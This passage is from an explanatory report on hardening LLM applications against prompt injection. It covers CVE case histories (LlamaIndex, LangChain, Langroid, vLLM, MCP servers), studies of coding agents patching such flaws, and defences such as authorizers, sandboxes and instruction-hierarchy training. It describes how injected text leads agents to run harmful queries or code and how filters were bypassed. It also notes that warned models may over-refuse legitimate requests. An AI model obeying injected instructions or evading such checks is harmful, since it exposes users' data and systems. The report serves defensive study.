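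Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did not check more often in the second round, but they chose better what to check and understood the results better. Practice with the tasks may account for part of the gain. In ordinary approval work, developers get no feedback on which commands they should have refused.

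#### Applying the measured rates

The 60% catch rate in the earlier illustration is close to Yan's result. At Anthropic's 13.6%, the same developer would miss a harmful action about every 23 working days. At the 5% measured late in long sessions, he would miss one about every 21 working days, almost as often as the colleague who reads nothing.

If each of the furniture firm's estimated 1.5 successful attacks a year ended in a visible request for approval, an account manager who caught 60% of them would reduce the number to about 0.6, and one who caught 13.6% would reduce it to about 1.3. Neither rate comes from people checking business email, so the firm would have to plant harmless test messages among its account manager's drafts to measure her own catch rate. That rate would not apply to the database query, which she never sees.

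## Repairing the code that receives model output

The account manager can't stop a harmful database query, because no one reviews it before it runs. The furniture firm therefore needs a check in the code that receives the model's output. The firm could search each query for suspicious words, or it could limit the operations the database allows the assistant to perform. A limit on operations is harder to evade, since an attacker can word the same operation in many ways. It also causes fewer false alarms, since a harmless query may contain a suspicious word.

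Ma and colleagues studied failed repairs and also concluded that the limit should be enforced at the sink, where the output takes effect, rather than on the output's wording. They had coding agents patch the flaws in LiLCVE and judged each patch with security tests, which run an exploit against the patched program, and functionality tests, which check that legitimate use still works. Many of the failed patches only filtered the model's text.

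Two of these patches, for LlamaIndex and ChuanhuChatGPT, failed in different ways. Ma and colleagues took both from categories that agents seldom repaired, so they show how such patches fail but not how often. LangChain's and Langroid's own developers also began with filters and had to keep revising them, which is separate evidence for the rule.

### Generated queries: LlamaIndex

In this category, an application asks the model for a query and sends it to the database unchanged. LlamaIndex's JSONalyze query engine worked this way. A developer gave it a list of records, and it loaded them into a temporary in-memory database using SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside the application. The model then turned a user's question into SQL, and SQLite ran it.

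According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail* (2025), an attacker could use prompt injection to create arbitrary files or make the service unavailable. The engine only had to read its temporary table, but nothing stopped a generated query from using SQLite's ATTACH DATABASE command, which can open or create a database file on disk.

The repair agent added a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to reject queries containing dangerous keywords. The filter also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" only as an identifier, such as a column name. A more elaborate pattern might distinguish keywords from identifiers, but it would have to reproduce SQLite's rules for reading a query, and any mistake could let a dangerous query through.

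According to Ma and colleagues, LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application registers and SQLite calls with a code for each operation a query would perform. Their authorizer denied the attach operation and allowed ordinary reads. SQLite calls it after interpreting the query, so column names don't affect the check and rewording the command doesn't evade it.

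Such a check can be very short. Tenancy for Laravel's *Disallow SQLite ATTACH* documents the same precaution in an unrelated web package, using a function that returns "deny" if the operation is an attach and "OK" otherwise. The application can no longer combine several database files, but the JSONalyze engine didn't need to.

If an authorizer denies only a single operation, the developer still has to think of every other dangerous one. For a feature that only reads data, it would be safer to allow reading and deny everything else. Even then, a permitted query could run for hours, so the application would also need a time limit on queries.

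The published repair may not have been complete. LlamaIndex's reference page for the main package directs users to a separate experimental package for the JSONalyze engine and warns that the engine "allows for arbitrary file creation" and should be run in a secure environment. The developers may have kept the warning as a precaution, or the authorizer may not cover every way of creating a file. The comparison with the keyword filter holds in either case, but a firm that installs the experimental package shouldn't assume the flaw is gone.

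The version numbers can also mislead users. The NVD record gives 0.5.1 as the fixed version, while OSV's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) lists releases up to 0.12.2 as affected. The number 0.5.1 probably belongs to the experimental package, because LlamaIndex's change log mentions the moved engine under version 0.5.2 of that package. A firm running version 0.12.0 of the main package could see that 0.12.0 is later than 0.5.1 and wrongly conclude that its installation was safe.

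### Output rendering: ChuanhuChatGPT

An application that inserts a model's text into a web page as HTML may let a script in that text run in the reader's browser. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, had this flaw (CVE-2024-3402). It displayed messages through Gradio, a library for building such interfaces, with Gradio's sanitisation switched off. The flaw was "stored", meaning that the application saved the harmful text and could display it again later.

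The repair agent added HTML escaping to the loop that prepares ordinary messages for display, so that a browser would show any HTML in them as text instead of interpreting it. This blocked three variants of the attack. However, an earlier line of code returned messages that already had the application's display wrapper, so they skipped the escaping and one exploit still worked.

ChuanhuChatGPT's developers turned sanitisation back on in the component that displays messages. Every message passes through that component, so they didn't need to find each route to it, and the setting would also cover any route added later.

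The two agent patches failed for different reasons. LlamaIndex's filter checked the query but didn't correctly determine what it would do, while ChuanhuChatGPT's escaping was suitable but wasn't applied to every message. A check at the sink avoids both problems because it applies to the actual operation, however the text got there.

Sanitisation can remove formatting that users want, such as expandable sections or embedded charts. Escaping everything is stricter, since even bold text would appear as raw HTML. A developer can configure a sanitiser to keep a short list of harmless elements, but an application that lets the model design interactive pages will still lose some of its function. Such an application could instead show those pages in a separate frame that has no access to the user's session.

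### Generated code: LangChain and Langroid

Generated code is the largest category in LiLCVE, and its sinks are usually easy to find because the application passes the model's text to a function that executes it. CVE-2023-29374 is a flaw of this kind in LLMMathChain, a LangChain component for answering maths questions. Arithmetic requires only numbers and a few operators, so the narrowest repair for a tool like this is an evaluator that supports nothing else. An attacker can't make such an evaluator open a file, however they word the expression, but the tool also loses the ability to answer questions that require a loop or a statistics library.

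Another LangChain component, PALChain, needed more than arithmetic. It solved reasoning problems by running Python code that the model wrote. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a 2025 conference paper, traced how its developers tried to make this safe:

1. PALChain originally ran the code without any checks (CVE-2023-36258). The developers added a filter that parsed the code and rejected imports and several named functions.
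2. Researchers found a built-in function, missing from the list, that could also import modules (CVE-2023-44467). The developers added it.
3. Researchers then reached dangerous functions through internal attributes of ordinary Python objects. The developers blocked those attributes too, but other ways around the filter remained.

The filter examined the parsed structure of the code, which made it more precise than a word search, but it still failed because Python offers many ways to reach the same function. A LangChain developer eventually renamed a proposed patch so that it no longer claimed to fix the problem, and wrote that filtering out specific elements could offer no guarantee. LangChain moved PALChain to an experimental package.

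Langroid's developers had similar trouble two years later. The original flaw (CVE-2025-46725) let a harmful expression reach a function that evaluates calculations on tables. According to INCIBE, version 0.53.15 sanitises the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors" and adds warnings to the documentation. *PT-2025-22276 · Langroid · Langroid*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, records a similar repair in the same release for a related flaw in another component, TableChatAgent.

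INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25481* (February 2026) described a way around the filter in Langroid's TableChatAgent. The filter had a list of permitted table operations, but one of its checks returned "false" for an invalid value instead of raising an error. The filter also left some internal Python attributes accessible, so an attacker could start from permitted operations and reach a function that executes code. Langroid's developers fixed this in version 0.59.32.

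Langroid was still vulnerable after that release. *CVE-2026-54769*, an account by the security company Averlon, describes a flaw in versions before 0.65.2. In a mode that allows full evaluation, Langroid tried to isolate an expression by giving it an empty set of local names. But Python keeps global names separately and automatically adds its built-in functions to them, so the expression could still reach functions that run system commands. Averlon lists the severity as 10 out of 10.

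A list of permitted operations is generally better than a list of forbidden ones, but the Langroid filter shows that it can fail too. The dangerous functions were still present in the interpreter, and code could reach them through permitted operations. The arithmetic evaluator is safer because it doesn't contain those functions.

#### Running generated code in a sandbox

If a product needs general-purpose Python, its developers can run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. The sandbox is often a container with its own files and restricted access to the rest of the machine. Suppose the furniture firm wants its assistant to draw sales charts with generated code. The orchestration layer could start a container without network access, copy in only the rows for the chart, and delete the container after collecting the picture. Harmful code could still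 produce a false chart or put the supplied rows into the picture, but it could not send the firm's password file to a stranger, because the container would have neither the file nor a network connection.

Shen and colleagues describe three limits of this approach. A service with millions of users may not be able to start a new container for every session, so its operators have to compromise, for instance by sharing containers between sessions. Containers are also unsuitable when a tool is meant to make a lasting change, such as updating the firm's database. Finally, someone has to decide what each container may do, since code that downloads exchange rates needs internet access that the sales charts don't.

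A developer of Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications, was more pessimistic and declined to repair a code-execution flaw (CVE-2024-42835), partly because there were too many ways to escape a sandbox. The developer held administrators responsible for keeping untrusted users away from the feature. Escapes do happen, but an attacker in a well-configured sandbox needs another flaw to get out, while an attacker who gets past a name filter in Python has the full privileges of the application. The possibility of escape is therefore a weak reason to go without a sandbox, though it is a reason to keep secrets out of it.

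### Tool arguments: mcp-markdownify-server

In this category, the model chooses a tool or its arguments, and the tool acts on that choice without checking it. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-5273, a flaw in the MCP server mcp-markdownify-server. An attacker can succeed with an ordinary-looking argument that points the tool at something it should not access, without making the model write code.

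As with the quotation tool, a schema usually can't prevent this, so the tool has to check where a file path leads and then open that same location. Otherwise, a link that changed after the check could lead it elsewhere. A tool that fetches web pages should similarly check the network address it is about to contact and repeat the check after every redirect.

The check belongs in the tool because several agents may use the same server, and their orchestration layers may lack information about how it interprets a path. Users lose some convenience. A document converter restricted to one folder can't open a file on the desktop until someone moves the file or permits another folder. A converter restricted to public addresses can't convert a page from the firm's internal site.

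Shen and colleagues also recommend dividing broad tools into narrower ones. A general code tool for data analysis could become separate tools for obtaining data, processing it and drawing charts. Each tool would then need fewer permissions, and its developer could define more precisely which arguments are legitimate. However, the agent would be less able to handle unanticipated requests.

### Output parsing: vLLM

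Software must convert the model's text into structured data before making a tool call, and this step can itself be a sink. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, passed arguments of unknown type to Python's `eval` function, which executes text as a Python expression.

CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory for CVE-2025-9141, explains that any logged-in user could run code on a vLLM server by getting the model to include that code in a tool argument. The server was vulnerable only if its operator had enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser. *CVE-2025-9141*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the parser was added to vLLM in July 2025 and that the developers released a patch on 20 August, the day the flaw was disclosed.

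The harmful code ran while vLLM was still parsing the tool call, before the call had reached the tool or an approval step, so a check at either point would have come too late. The parser should build only data, such as numbers, text and lists, and either reject a value it doesn't recognise or keep it as plain text. This removes almost no functionality, since a tool argument has no legitimate reason to run code during parsing. At worst, a tool receives an unusual value as text and has to convert it.

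Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That requirement may offer less protection when vLLM serves an agent, because the agent's software has already logged in and an outsider's email might reach the model through the agent's account.

### How developers repaired 221 flaws

Shen and colleagues looked at repairs across many more projects. They collected 221 flaws in 50 popular open-source agent applications, using CVE records, security advisories and GitHub issue discussions. The discussions matter because developers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing a vulnerability record. Many of the flaws were ordinary web or access-control problems, but the most common root cause, with 52 cases, was an application passing model output straight to a tool without adequate checks.

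Developers tried to repair 159 of the flaws. When they did, the median time was 11 days. They sometimes used more than one method for the same flaw:

| What developers did | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Filtered unsafe values | 93 |
| Replaced the code with a safer implementation | 34 |
| Published a security warning | 25 |
| Removed the feature | 13 |
| Moved the code to an experimental package | 12 |
| Isolated the code | 2 |

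Of the 159 attempted repairs, 104 made the flaw unexploitable and 12 worked only if users configured the application correctly. The remaining 43 (27%) left the flaw exploitable. In 17 of these, the developers only published a warning or moved the code to an experimental package, neither of which protects people who still use the feature. In another 24, they added a filter that attackers could bypass.

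Filtering failed in about a quarter of the cases where developers used it (24 of 93), which is a poor record for a security measure. A filter can be reliable when the developer can define the safe values exactly, as when it allows only files inside one folder. PALChain's filter had to separate safe Python programs from dangerous ones, which is much harder.

Repairs failed more often when model output went to a tool. There were 52 flaws of this type, and they account for 24 of the 43 failed repairs. At least 46% of attempts to repair them therefore failed, compared with at most 18% for other flaws (19 failures in at least 107 attempts). Shen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the open-ended purpose of many agents, which leaves developers unsure what to forbid.

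The 27% may also be too low. Shen and colleagues could classify a repair as ineffective only if they knew of a way around it, and some bypasses appear much later. Langroid's May 2025 filter could have passed as a complete repair until the February 2026 bypass.

#### Trade-offs that developers accepted

Some developers thought a complete repair would remove too much of the product's function. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run that software to test it. If a user asks for a disk-cleaning program, the test has to delete files, so a ban on deletion would block a legitimate request. A MetaGPT developer acknowledged the code-execution flaw (CVE-2024-23750) but described the response to it as a trade-off between security and functionality.

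LlamaIndex's developers made a similar argument about CVE-2024-23751, a flaw that let a user's question lead the model to write a query that deleted a table. They replied that text-to-SQL features would always have exploits and that application developers must use those features safely. They had a point, because a library's developers can't know which tables a firm wants to expose. But they could still make read-only access the default and require application developers to enable write access.

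LangChain's experimental package was a compromise of this kind, letting contributors keep publishing new ideas without presenting them as ready for use in products. The 12 repairs that depend on configuration also leave part of the work to users, and Shen and colleagues doubt that most users know enough about security to do it correctly. An experimental label or a configuration option is most useful when the default is safe and users have to act deliberately to weaken it.

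### Choosing and combining the limits

*LLM agents security duality* is one of several surveys that recommend giving tools few privileges and isolating them.

 The 2026 survey calls this "capability confinement". The methods control different things, so developers often need more than one:

| Method | What it controls | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The values a tool accepts | The model uses a permitted value for the wrong purpose | Unusual but legitimate values fail |
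| Restricted interpreter | The operations that generated code or a query can perform | The model misuses a permitted operation | Users lose general-purpose code |
| Sandbox | The files, network and secrets that running code can reach | The code misuses what is in the sandbox, or escapes | Computing time and administration |
| Low-privilege credentials | The data and operations that a database or service allows | The model misuses data within those privileges | Someone has to maintain separate accounts |

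A sandbox would do little for the furniture firm's database tool, because the tool has to contact the real database. A restricted interpreter, such as an authorizer that allows only reading, would stop a query from deleting orders but would still let it read other customers' orders. Checking the query's text for the right customer number is unreliable, because a query can mention that number and still return everyone's orders.

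The firm could instead give the assistant a read-only database account and have the database limit each session to one customer's rows. A query for every order in the table would then return only that customer's orders. Many database systems support row-level rules like this. The account must also lack permission to change the rule or switch to another customer.

The customer number has to come from somewhere the attacker can't influence. If the model supplied it as an argument, a hostile email could cause it to supply a different one. The account manager should therefore select the customer on her screen, and the orchestration layer should pass that selection to the database without involving the model. Her selection also shows which customer she asked about, information the testing tools lacked.

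She would lose the ability to ask the assistant which customers bought the same chair. The firm could restore part of this ability with a separate tool that runs a fixed query and returns only totals. Neither tool would stop the assistant from emailing the selected customer's orders to the wrong person, so the firm would still need to have the mail tool check the recipient or limit what the agent as a whole can do after reading an outsider's text.

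## Having coding agents write the patch

The furniture firm's developer could ask a coding agent to write the new limit on the database tool. Ma and colleagues tested how well agents do this kind of work. In the revised version of their study, they ran five repair agents on four models each, and each of the 20 combinations tried to patch flaws from LiLCVE's set of 116. The best combination repaired just over half of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, and the average combination about a quarter.

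### How the tests work

A patch may block only the known version of an exploit and leave the flaw in place, so Ma and colleagues included several variants of the exploit in the security tests. Their main measure, Pass@1, is the share of flaws for which a single repair attempt passes all the security and functionality tests.

For the furniture firm's database tool, one variant could request another customer's orders, a second could request every customer's orders, and a third could reach the same orders through a different table. The functionality tests would check that the account manager still gets the selected customer's orders, and the correct result for a quarter with no orders. A patch that made the tool return nothing would pass every security test but fail the functionality tests.

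The security tests feed every patched program the same recorded malicious output, as if a model had just produced it. They don't use a live model because it might follow the attacker's instructions in one run and refuse in the next, and a useless patch would pass whenever the model refused.

Because the test replays recorded output, it gives no credit to a patch that works by changing what the model writes. If an agent only adds a warning to the prompt, the recorded output stays the same and the exploit still succeeds. That is a reasonable result for a security test, because a warning can't guarantee safe output. But Pass@1 therefore measures the checks after the model's output, not how often an attack would succeed against the whole product.

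The agents also had an easier task than a developer who suspects a flaw but hasn't found it. In the first version of the study, Ma and colleagues gave each agent a problem statement with the type of flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the expected behaviour, along with a container that held the vulnerable program and the libraries it needed.

### How many flaws the agents repaired

| | LLM-in-the-loop | LLM-ecosystem |
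|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 75 |
| Mean Pass@1 over the 20 combinations | 25.8% | 36.6% |
| Size of the repair (median changed lines) | 43 | 14 |

OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, did best on the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, repairing 22 of the 41 (53.7%) with the model GPT-5.2-Codex. The 95% interval is about 38% to 69%, by the same approximation as for the severity ratings. The average combination of agent and model repaired between 10 and 11 flaws.

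The results by category are based on even fewer cases. Output rendering, the category that includes ChuanhuChatGPT, had a Pass@1 of 0% in 15 of the 20 combinations. The category has only four flaws, so a single success would raise a combination's score to 25%. An agent with a 50% chance of repairing each rendering flaw would still fail on all four about 6% of the time.

The 20 combinations add little certainty here because they all worked on the same four flaws. Some of those may be difficult for reasons unrelated to rendering, such as code with several routes to the screen. The result is a reason to review an agent's rendering patches closely, but it can't establish a failure rate for the category. Generated queries, with seven flaws, were another weak category.

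### Whether a model in the path makes a flaw harder to repair

Ma and colleagues argue that LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are harder to repair than other flaws. The gap of 10.8 percentage points supports this, but the two groups of flaws also differ in other ways, so the researchers used a regression to account for those differences and reported the results as odds ratios.

If *p* is the probability that a patch passes, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). At the mean pass rates, the odds are 0.258/0.742 = 0.35 for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 0.366/0.634 = 0.58 for LLM-ecosystem flaws, a ratio of 0.60. The regression produced a similar ratio, 0.578, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.957. The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the two kinds of flaw.

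The interval is wide because the experiment covers few flaws, despite many attempts. If all 20 combinations tried all 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws, they made 820 attempts, but 20 attempts at one difficult flaw provide little information about the others. Treating every attempt as independent would have given a far too narrow interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.70.

When Ma and colleagues combined all their controls, the odds ratio rose to 0.776. Applied to the LLM-ecosystem pass rate of 36.6%, that ratio gives a pass rate of about 31%, a gap of 6 points instead of 11. They give no interval for this estimate in the text. If it is about as uncertain as the earlier one, the interval would run from roughly 0.47 to 1.28, which includes 1.

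In the experiment, these agents repaired fewer of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws in LiLCVE. This doesn't establish that such flaws are inherently harder to repair, because other differences between the groups may explain much of the gap, and chance could explain the rest.

The size of the repairs is one such difference. A 43-line patch leaves more room for mistakes than a 14-line one, whether or not a model is involved. But size is hard to control for, since a developer may need more code because a model's output is so varied. In that case, the extra lines are part of what makes the flaw hard to fix.

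Repairs by people can also be large and incomplete. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 flaws in MCP servers. Developers changed a mean of 203.6 lines in 3.3 files to fix one. A few very large changes can raise a mean, so this figure isn't comparable with the median of 43. Of the 41 repairs Shi and colleagues could assess, 4 (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable.

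Human developers also write incomplete patches. In mcp-markdownify-server, a flaw let a web-page converter contact addresses inside a private network (CVE-2025-5276). The developer added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check came from another project and could be bypassed in every way already known there. The LiLCVE experiment had no human group, so it doesn't show whether agents or human developers leave such gaps more often.

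#### The comparison with conventional software

Ma and colleagues also compare their results with seven leaderboard scores for repairing conventional software. Six of the scores come from SWE-bench, a collection of ordinary software issues from GitHub. Fixing an ordinary bug, such as a wrong date format, doesn't involve stopping an attacker, so these scores aren't a baseline for repairing security flaws.

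A prominent figure in the first version has the same problem. Ma and colleagues wrote that Pass@1 could reach 71.8% on traditional software vulnerabilities, but that number was OpenHands's score on a version of SWE-bench.

A better comparison would use conventional security flaws and judge patches by both security and functionality. *Vul4Py* (2026) has 100 such flaws in Python programs. Even with hints about where to make the fix, OpenHands produced patches that passed both the security and functionality tests for 43 of them. Manual review confirmed that 41 of the 43 were correct.

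OpenHands did worse on these conventional flaws than in its best result on the LLM-in-the-loop flaws in LiLCVE. The kind of flaw that agents patch less successfully can therefore easily change with the benchmark. The comparison doesn't show that conventional flaws are harder, because the two experiments may have used different models and the flaws differ in many other ways.

### Why the patches failed

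In the revised study, 469 failed attempts produced a patch. Of these patches, 339 (72.3%) passed one kind of test and failed the other. They either blocked the attack but broke legitimate use, or preserved legitimate use but left an attack open. The remaining 130 failed both kinds of test.

The 72.3% is a share of failed patches, not of all patches. If the 469 failed attempts cover only LLM-in-the-loop flaws and every combination tried to patch all 41, about 212 other attempts succeeded, and the 339 would make up about half of all patches.

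A patch that passes only one kind of test may not be even partly correct. A patch that changes nothing important will pass the functionality tests, because the original program already worked for legitimate users. It is also easy to block the exploit if the patched program doesn't have to remain useful.

In the first version, the agent's patch for LlamaIndex's finance chatbot component (CVE-2024-12909) only wrapped the model's query in a function that marks a string as SQL text. The function doesn't restrict what the query can do, so the database would still have run a harmful one. Ma and colleagues concluded that the agent had treated the model's output as trusted and applied a conventional remedy. Even parameterised queries wouldn't have helped, because the model wrote the entire query.

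The other patch was for Vanna, the charting library (CVE-2024-5565). The agent added a check immediately before the model's code ran and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment. This stopped the exploit, but the check also rejected more than 20 kinds of code element, including imports and loops, and ordinary charts no longer worked.

The Vanna patch put its check at the sink, as the developers' successful repairs of LlamaIndex and ChuanhuChatGPT did. Its failure shows that a check in the right place must also let the product work as intended. A sandbox would have suited Vanna better.

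An agent may not be able to tell from the code which functions a firm is willing to lose. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents this information, though they didn't test whether it helps. The furniture firm's developer could tell the agent which limits the database tool needs, and that the firm can accept losing searches across customers. If he asked only for protection against prompt injection, the agent might add a filter for suspicious phrases and stop there.

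#### Attempts that never produced a usable patch

Some agents failed before anyone could test their work. In the first version, this happened in 119 of 626 failed attempts (19%), and the reasons varied with the agent's design:

- SWE-agent, which works through repeated terminal commands, mostly ran out of its budget or permitted steps. This caused 16 of its 18 failures of this type with GPT-5.2-Codex.
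- Agentless follows a fixed sequence of locating the flaw, repairing it and checking the result. When it produced no patch, it had usually failed to find the right place in the code.
- AutoCodeRover often wrote a change that the software couldn't apply, for instance because the indentation didn't match the original file. This happened 12 times with GPT-5.2-Codex.

A more capable model reduced some of these errors. OpenHands had up to nine formatting failures with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5.2-Codex. The developer can notice such failures immediately, so they are less dangerous than a patch that looks finished but still allows an attack.

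### What the first version reported

The first version's repair experiment covered 101 flaws under the broader definition. Ma and colleagues tested the same number of agents but only two models. They ran AutoCodeRover and Agentless on 71 of the flaws because those two agents handle only Python projects.

| Agent | Repaired with GPT-4o | Repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex | Average cost with GPT-5.2-Codex | Average steps with GPT-5.2-Codex |
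|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 9 of 101 | 54 of 101 | $0.44 | 25 |
| SWE-agent | 22 of 101 | 49 of 101 | $0.49 | 42 |
| Aider | 20 of 101 | 39 of 101 | $0.26 | Not reported |
| AutoCodeRover | 9 of 71 | 26 of 71 | $0.49 | 30 |
| Agentless | 11 of 71 | 25 of 71 | $0.72 | Not reported |

OpenHands had the worst result with GPT-4o and the best with GPT-5.2-Codex, which suggests that a score depends on the combination of agent and model, not on the agent alone. The newer model took more steps and used more text, yet it cost less per attempt with four of the five agents. OpenHands went from 8 steps to 25 while its average cost fell from $0.68 to $0.44. At these prices, paying a developer to review the patch would cost a firm far more than the attempt itself.

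Some of GPT-5.2-Codex's success could also come from having seen the developers' repairs in training. Ma and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because its training data ended before the flaws became public, so it couldn't have memorised those repairs, but they don't say the same of the newer model. Memorised repairs wouldn't help with a flaw in the furniture firm's private code.

OpenHands's best result in the first version, 53.47%, is almost the same as its 53.7% in the revised version, but this is probably a coincidence. The first set included many flaws that don't need any output from a model, and Ma and colleagues judged the patches differently. Five researchers read every patch and discussed any disagreements, using the exploit and available tests only as preliminary evidence.

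In the first version, OpenHands and SWE-agent with GPT-5.2-Codex each repaired 8 of the 28 flaws related to prompt injection (28.57%), and no other combination of agent and model did better. This group is closer to the revised definition than the full set of 101, but OpenHands's repair rate on it was only about half the 53.7% it later reached on 41 flaws. The choice of flaws may account for the difference, or the researchers may have rejected patches that automatic tests would accept. Chance may also have contributed, since both sets are small.

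### Errors in the published figures

The revised paper contains several mistakes that make its details less reliable. One sentence swaps the LLM-in-the-loop and LLM-ecosystem groups, so quoting it alone would attribute one group's result to the other. In four rows of the main table of repair results, the category counts do not match the totals. Ma and colleagues appear to have swapped entries between two of those rows.

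The breakdown of failures has a similar problem. Each of its five rows adds up to more than the number of failed attempts, possibly because some attempts were counted under several causes. The category results and the causes of failure are therefore less reliable than the overall pass rates, and a small difference between two combinations within a category may only reflect a misplaced entry.

In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues say they inspected all of the more than 1,000 patches that the agents generated. Their results table implies 890 attempts, of which 119 failed before producing a usable patch, leaving 771. The higher count may include some of Agentless's intermediate candidates, since Agentless writes 40 for each flaw and submits one.

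### Results for later models

GPT-5.2-Codex is no longer the newest model for this work, but no published study appears to have tested later 2026 models on a set of LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The closest evidence comes from tests on general security flaws.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 250 tasks, made by inserting new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects. Agents are told what the software must withstand, but not which weaknesses it contains or where. A patch must block the exploits and preserve the original functions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Pass@1 at 67.1%, ahead of Muse Wonder (66.1%), Gemini 4 Argon (65.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (64.2%).

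These agents had to find the flaws as well as repair them, and they still scored higher than the best combination did on LiLCVE. This is some reason to expect later models to do better on LLM-in-the-loop flaws too. *CWE-bench* includes the weakness type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give no separate result for it. Such a result would cover at most 8 of the 250 tasks, because the 27 injection tasks cover 20 types and each task has only one type.

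A much lower score on another benchmark shows how much results depend on the tasks. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build 353 vulnerable programs, then tested nine recent models. The best configuration succeeded on 28.33% of the tasks. To succeed, an agent had to find and repair every flaw planted in a program. An agent with a 70% chance of repairing each of three flaws, independently of the others, would succeed only 34% of the time. A model's score on one of these benchmarks therefore gives little basis for predicting its score on LiLCVE.

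*CWE-bench* also shows how much the result of a single attempt depends on luck. Each agent tried every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once, but on 66 tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A firm could request several patches, but it would need tests good enough to identify a correct one. If the tests checked only the original exploit, more attempts would also produce more patches that pass without repairing the flaw.

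To avoid this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges inspect patches, then reviewed by hand the cases where the judges disagreed with the automatic tests. They added checks where the tests had accepted incomplete repairs, and replaced checks that rejected correct patches for differing from the expected one. The tests also reject the published repair of the project's original flaw, so an agent can't succeed by reproducing it from memory.

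### Repair tools for LLM applications

No published tool appears to be designed specifically for repairing LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. Some recent tools address part of the problem:

| Tool | What it changes | What is missing for these flaws |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRepair | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Flaws that depend on a model's output |
| SelfHeal | Faulty code in LLM agents | A focus on attacks |
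| SpellSmith | Tool descriptions and the steps around a tool call | A repair of the vulnerable code |

*AgenticRepair* (2026) gives an agent information about a program's structure, runtime behaviour and change history. The agent repaired 220 of 300 conventional flaws (73%), 86 more than the best general agent in the comparison. Similar information might help an agent trace a model's output to every sink, but this is untested.

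*SelfHeal* (2026) is closer in subject because it repairs bugs in the code of LLM agents. One agent writes a fix using rules drawn from earlier repairs, and a second agent, the critic, reviews it. If the critic rejects three versions, SelfHeal returns the last one anyway. A developer fixing an ordinary bug can use the rejected draft as a starting point, but if the bug is a security flaw and patches are installed automatically, a patch that the critic rejected could go into use.

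SpellSmith, the system that Shi and colleagues built, leaves the code alone. It adds warnings to the descriptions of risky tools, stating which arguments an attacker might control and which requests the model should refuse. It also asks the model to reconsider each tool call before the call runs. Shi and colleagues tested this with 792 malicious prompts aimed at known flaws in MCP servers, using GPT-4o:

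| Tool description | Attack success without reconsideration | Attack success with reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| Warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The wrong warning worked almost as well as the right one, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests, but Shi and colleagues do not report testing for this. Their results therefore cover only security, which is one part of the standard that Ma and colleagues applied to patches. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the warnings.

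SpellSmith could be useful to a firm that depends on someone else's server and can't change the server's code. Shi and colleagues found that developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a reported flaw in an MCP server, and a warning could reduce the risk in the meantime. But the server would still accept the harmful argument from any model that didn't follow the warning, and from anyone who called it directly.

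## Limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text

Suppose the furniture firm has repaired its database tool so that it returns only the selected customer's orders. A hostile email then leads the assistant to send those orders to a stranger. Both tools worked as designed, because the database returned rows that the account manager was entitled to see and the mail server delivered a valid message. The firm can't ban new recipients, because customers sometimes ask it to copy in their accountants. The flaw is that the assistant let an outsider's text determine where it sent one tool's output, and patching either tool alone wouldn't fix that.

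Developers have tried training the model to rank instructions by their source, filtering suspicious text before the model reads it, and restricting what the surrounding software lets the agent do. Training and filtering depend on a model responding correctly to an attack, whereas software restrictions can hold even when the attack has fooled the model.

### Training the model and filtering its input

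Instruction-hierarchy training dates from 2024. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes it as teaching a model to put privileged instructions ahead of lower-priority content. SecAlign, a related method, uses preference optimisation to train a model on pairs of answers. The answer marked as better follows the user's request, and the other follows an instruction in the outside data.

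Later tests show that such training helps. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured an attack success rate of 4.8% for Meta's SecAlign-trained model and 39.9% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, so the rate could be higher against an attacker who adapts.

*AgentSys* (2026) argues that the weakness grows as models become more capable, because a model that follows instructions better also follows an attacker's instructions better. The results for 2026 models don't fit this well, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are highly capable and resisted most attacks. Some attacks still succeeded, though, and training a model to resist them doesn't guarantee that it will resist one in the next email it reads.

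A filter is a separate classifier or LLM that blocks or removes text resembling an attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on attacks against a GPT-4o-mini agent. It stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

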